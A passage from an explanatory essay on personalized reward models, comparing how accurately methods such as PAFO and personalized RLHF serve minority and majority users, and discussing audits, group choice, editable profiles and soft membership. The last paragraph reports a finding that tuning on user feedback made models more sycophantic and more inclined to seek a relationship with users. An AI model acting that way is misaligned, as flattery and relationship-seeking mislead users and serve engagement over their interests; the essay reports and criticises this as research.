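Here q is the probability that a model gives to the user's actual choice, and the cross-entropy CE is smallest when the two probabilities match. For majority users, the original model replaces the specialist. If the specialist gives a minority user's choice a probability of 90% and the final model gives it 60%, the second term pushes the final model towards 90%. Training requires group labels, but the final model needs only the user's vector and examples.

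| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Personalized RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalized RLHF, minority weighted more | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
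| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Every per-user method was less accurate for minorities than for the majority. This counts against individual models only if another approach serves minorities better. On DSP, personalized RLHF was more than twice as accurate for the minority as a pooled model, but variational preference learning left minorities slightly worse off than pooling did, so it would fail the rationality test.

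PAFO improved on Personalized RLHF by nearly five points for both minorities. On Personal-LLM, the gain was 14 correct answers out of 300, which could easily be due to chance. The DSP result is stronger because it is based on 1,500 answers. The specialists were much more accurate for minorities than PAFO was, so a developer who knew which users belonged to a minority could serve them better with a separate model. This supports group-wise models more than Zhao and colleagues' framing suggests.

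The simulated users also suit group-wise models. Those in DSP belonged to five types by design, and nearly every user in Personal-LLM followed just one of the ten reward models. Someone with a unique combination of tastes would have no specialist to learn from.

### Why audits need recorded groups

If a developer never records anyone's race, age or religion, nobody can check whether the model serves some groups worse. Leaving out these attributes also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a person's name, dialect or interests can still affect the model's answers. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore recommend collecting race to measure performance even where it shouldn't affect predictions, and telling people that this is the purpose.

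Latent groups can't replace recorded ones, such as race, in an audit. If the latent groups cut across race, as they did for chatbot safety, every latent group could have the same average accuracy even if predictions within each one were worse for Black users than for White users.

Guessing people's groups is also a poor substitute for knowing them. Suppose a reward model is 75% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another of equal size. If the auditor guesses membership correctly 80% of the time, each guessed group is a mixture of the two, and the measured accuracies are 73% and 67%, so the ten-point gap appears to be only six points. It is better to ask a sample of volunteers to disclose their attributes, and to keep this information away from the system that personalizes answers. This requires data from far fewer people than recording everyone's attributes would.

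### Choice, editing and limits

Letting people choose their group answers the complaint that they have no say and much of the complaint about inference. The choices could describe how the model behaves, such as "brief answers, no religious content", so that people don't have to declare an identity. The pooled model should be one of the options. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by their country of birth, because they can to some extent choose their values but not where they were born.

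Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests also show when people have a reason to report their group honestly. If their own group's model is the most accurate for them, they gain nothing by claiming to belong to another group. If another group's model suits someone better, a developer can let them choose it. People can still choose badly, and those who never open the settings will get the default.

Editable profiles allow finer corrections. A system could show someone the written description it has inferred and let them change or delete parts of it. Vectors offer no comparable way to correct a mistake. But editing helps only if it has the expected effect. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by showing Gemini two profiles and two sets of predictions and asking which belonged together. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers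 had picked the profiles whose predictions differed most, though, so small edits might have less predictable effects.

With soft membership, a person can belong partly to several groups. If two of a user's three choices match the first group in the earlier example, the user has about a 73% chance of belonging to it. The reward model should then predict that the user will prefer that group's response with a probability of 61%, instead of the 73% it would predict for someone who definitely belonged to the group. But a language model trained on the resulting rewards can lose this uncertainty. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1 and two responses that start out equally likely, it would give the first group's response about 99% of the time.

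Soft membership helps more when a compromise exists. In the example about inflation, Ana wanted detail, Ben wanted plain language, and answer C offered a fair amount of both. If a new user is like either Ana or Ben, C has the highest expected reward unless one match is more than two-thirds likely. Lerner and colleagues found a related benefit in combining models from different demographic groups with equal weights. The combination predicted the judgements of people who belonged to more than one of those groups better than a single model trained on all the judgements.

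Some behaviour shouldn't adapt to anyone's preferences, however accurately a developer has learned them. Kirk and colleagues found that tuning on people's feedback made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, but the researchers worry about the long-term effects. Both the pooled and the personal model changed in this way, so choosing between groups and individuals won't prevent it. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which would keep accuracy and safety the same for everyone. It would also make a wrong assignment less harmful, because someone in the wrong group might get an answer that is too long or too formal but would still get the same facts.
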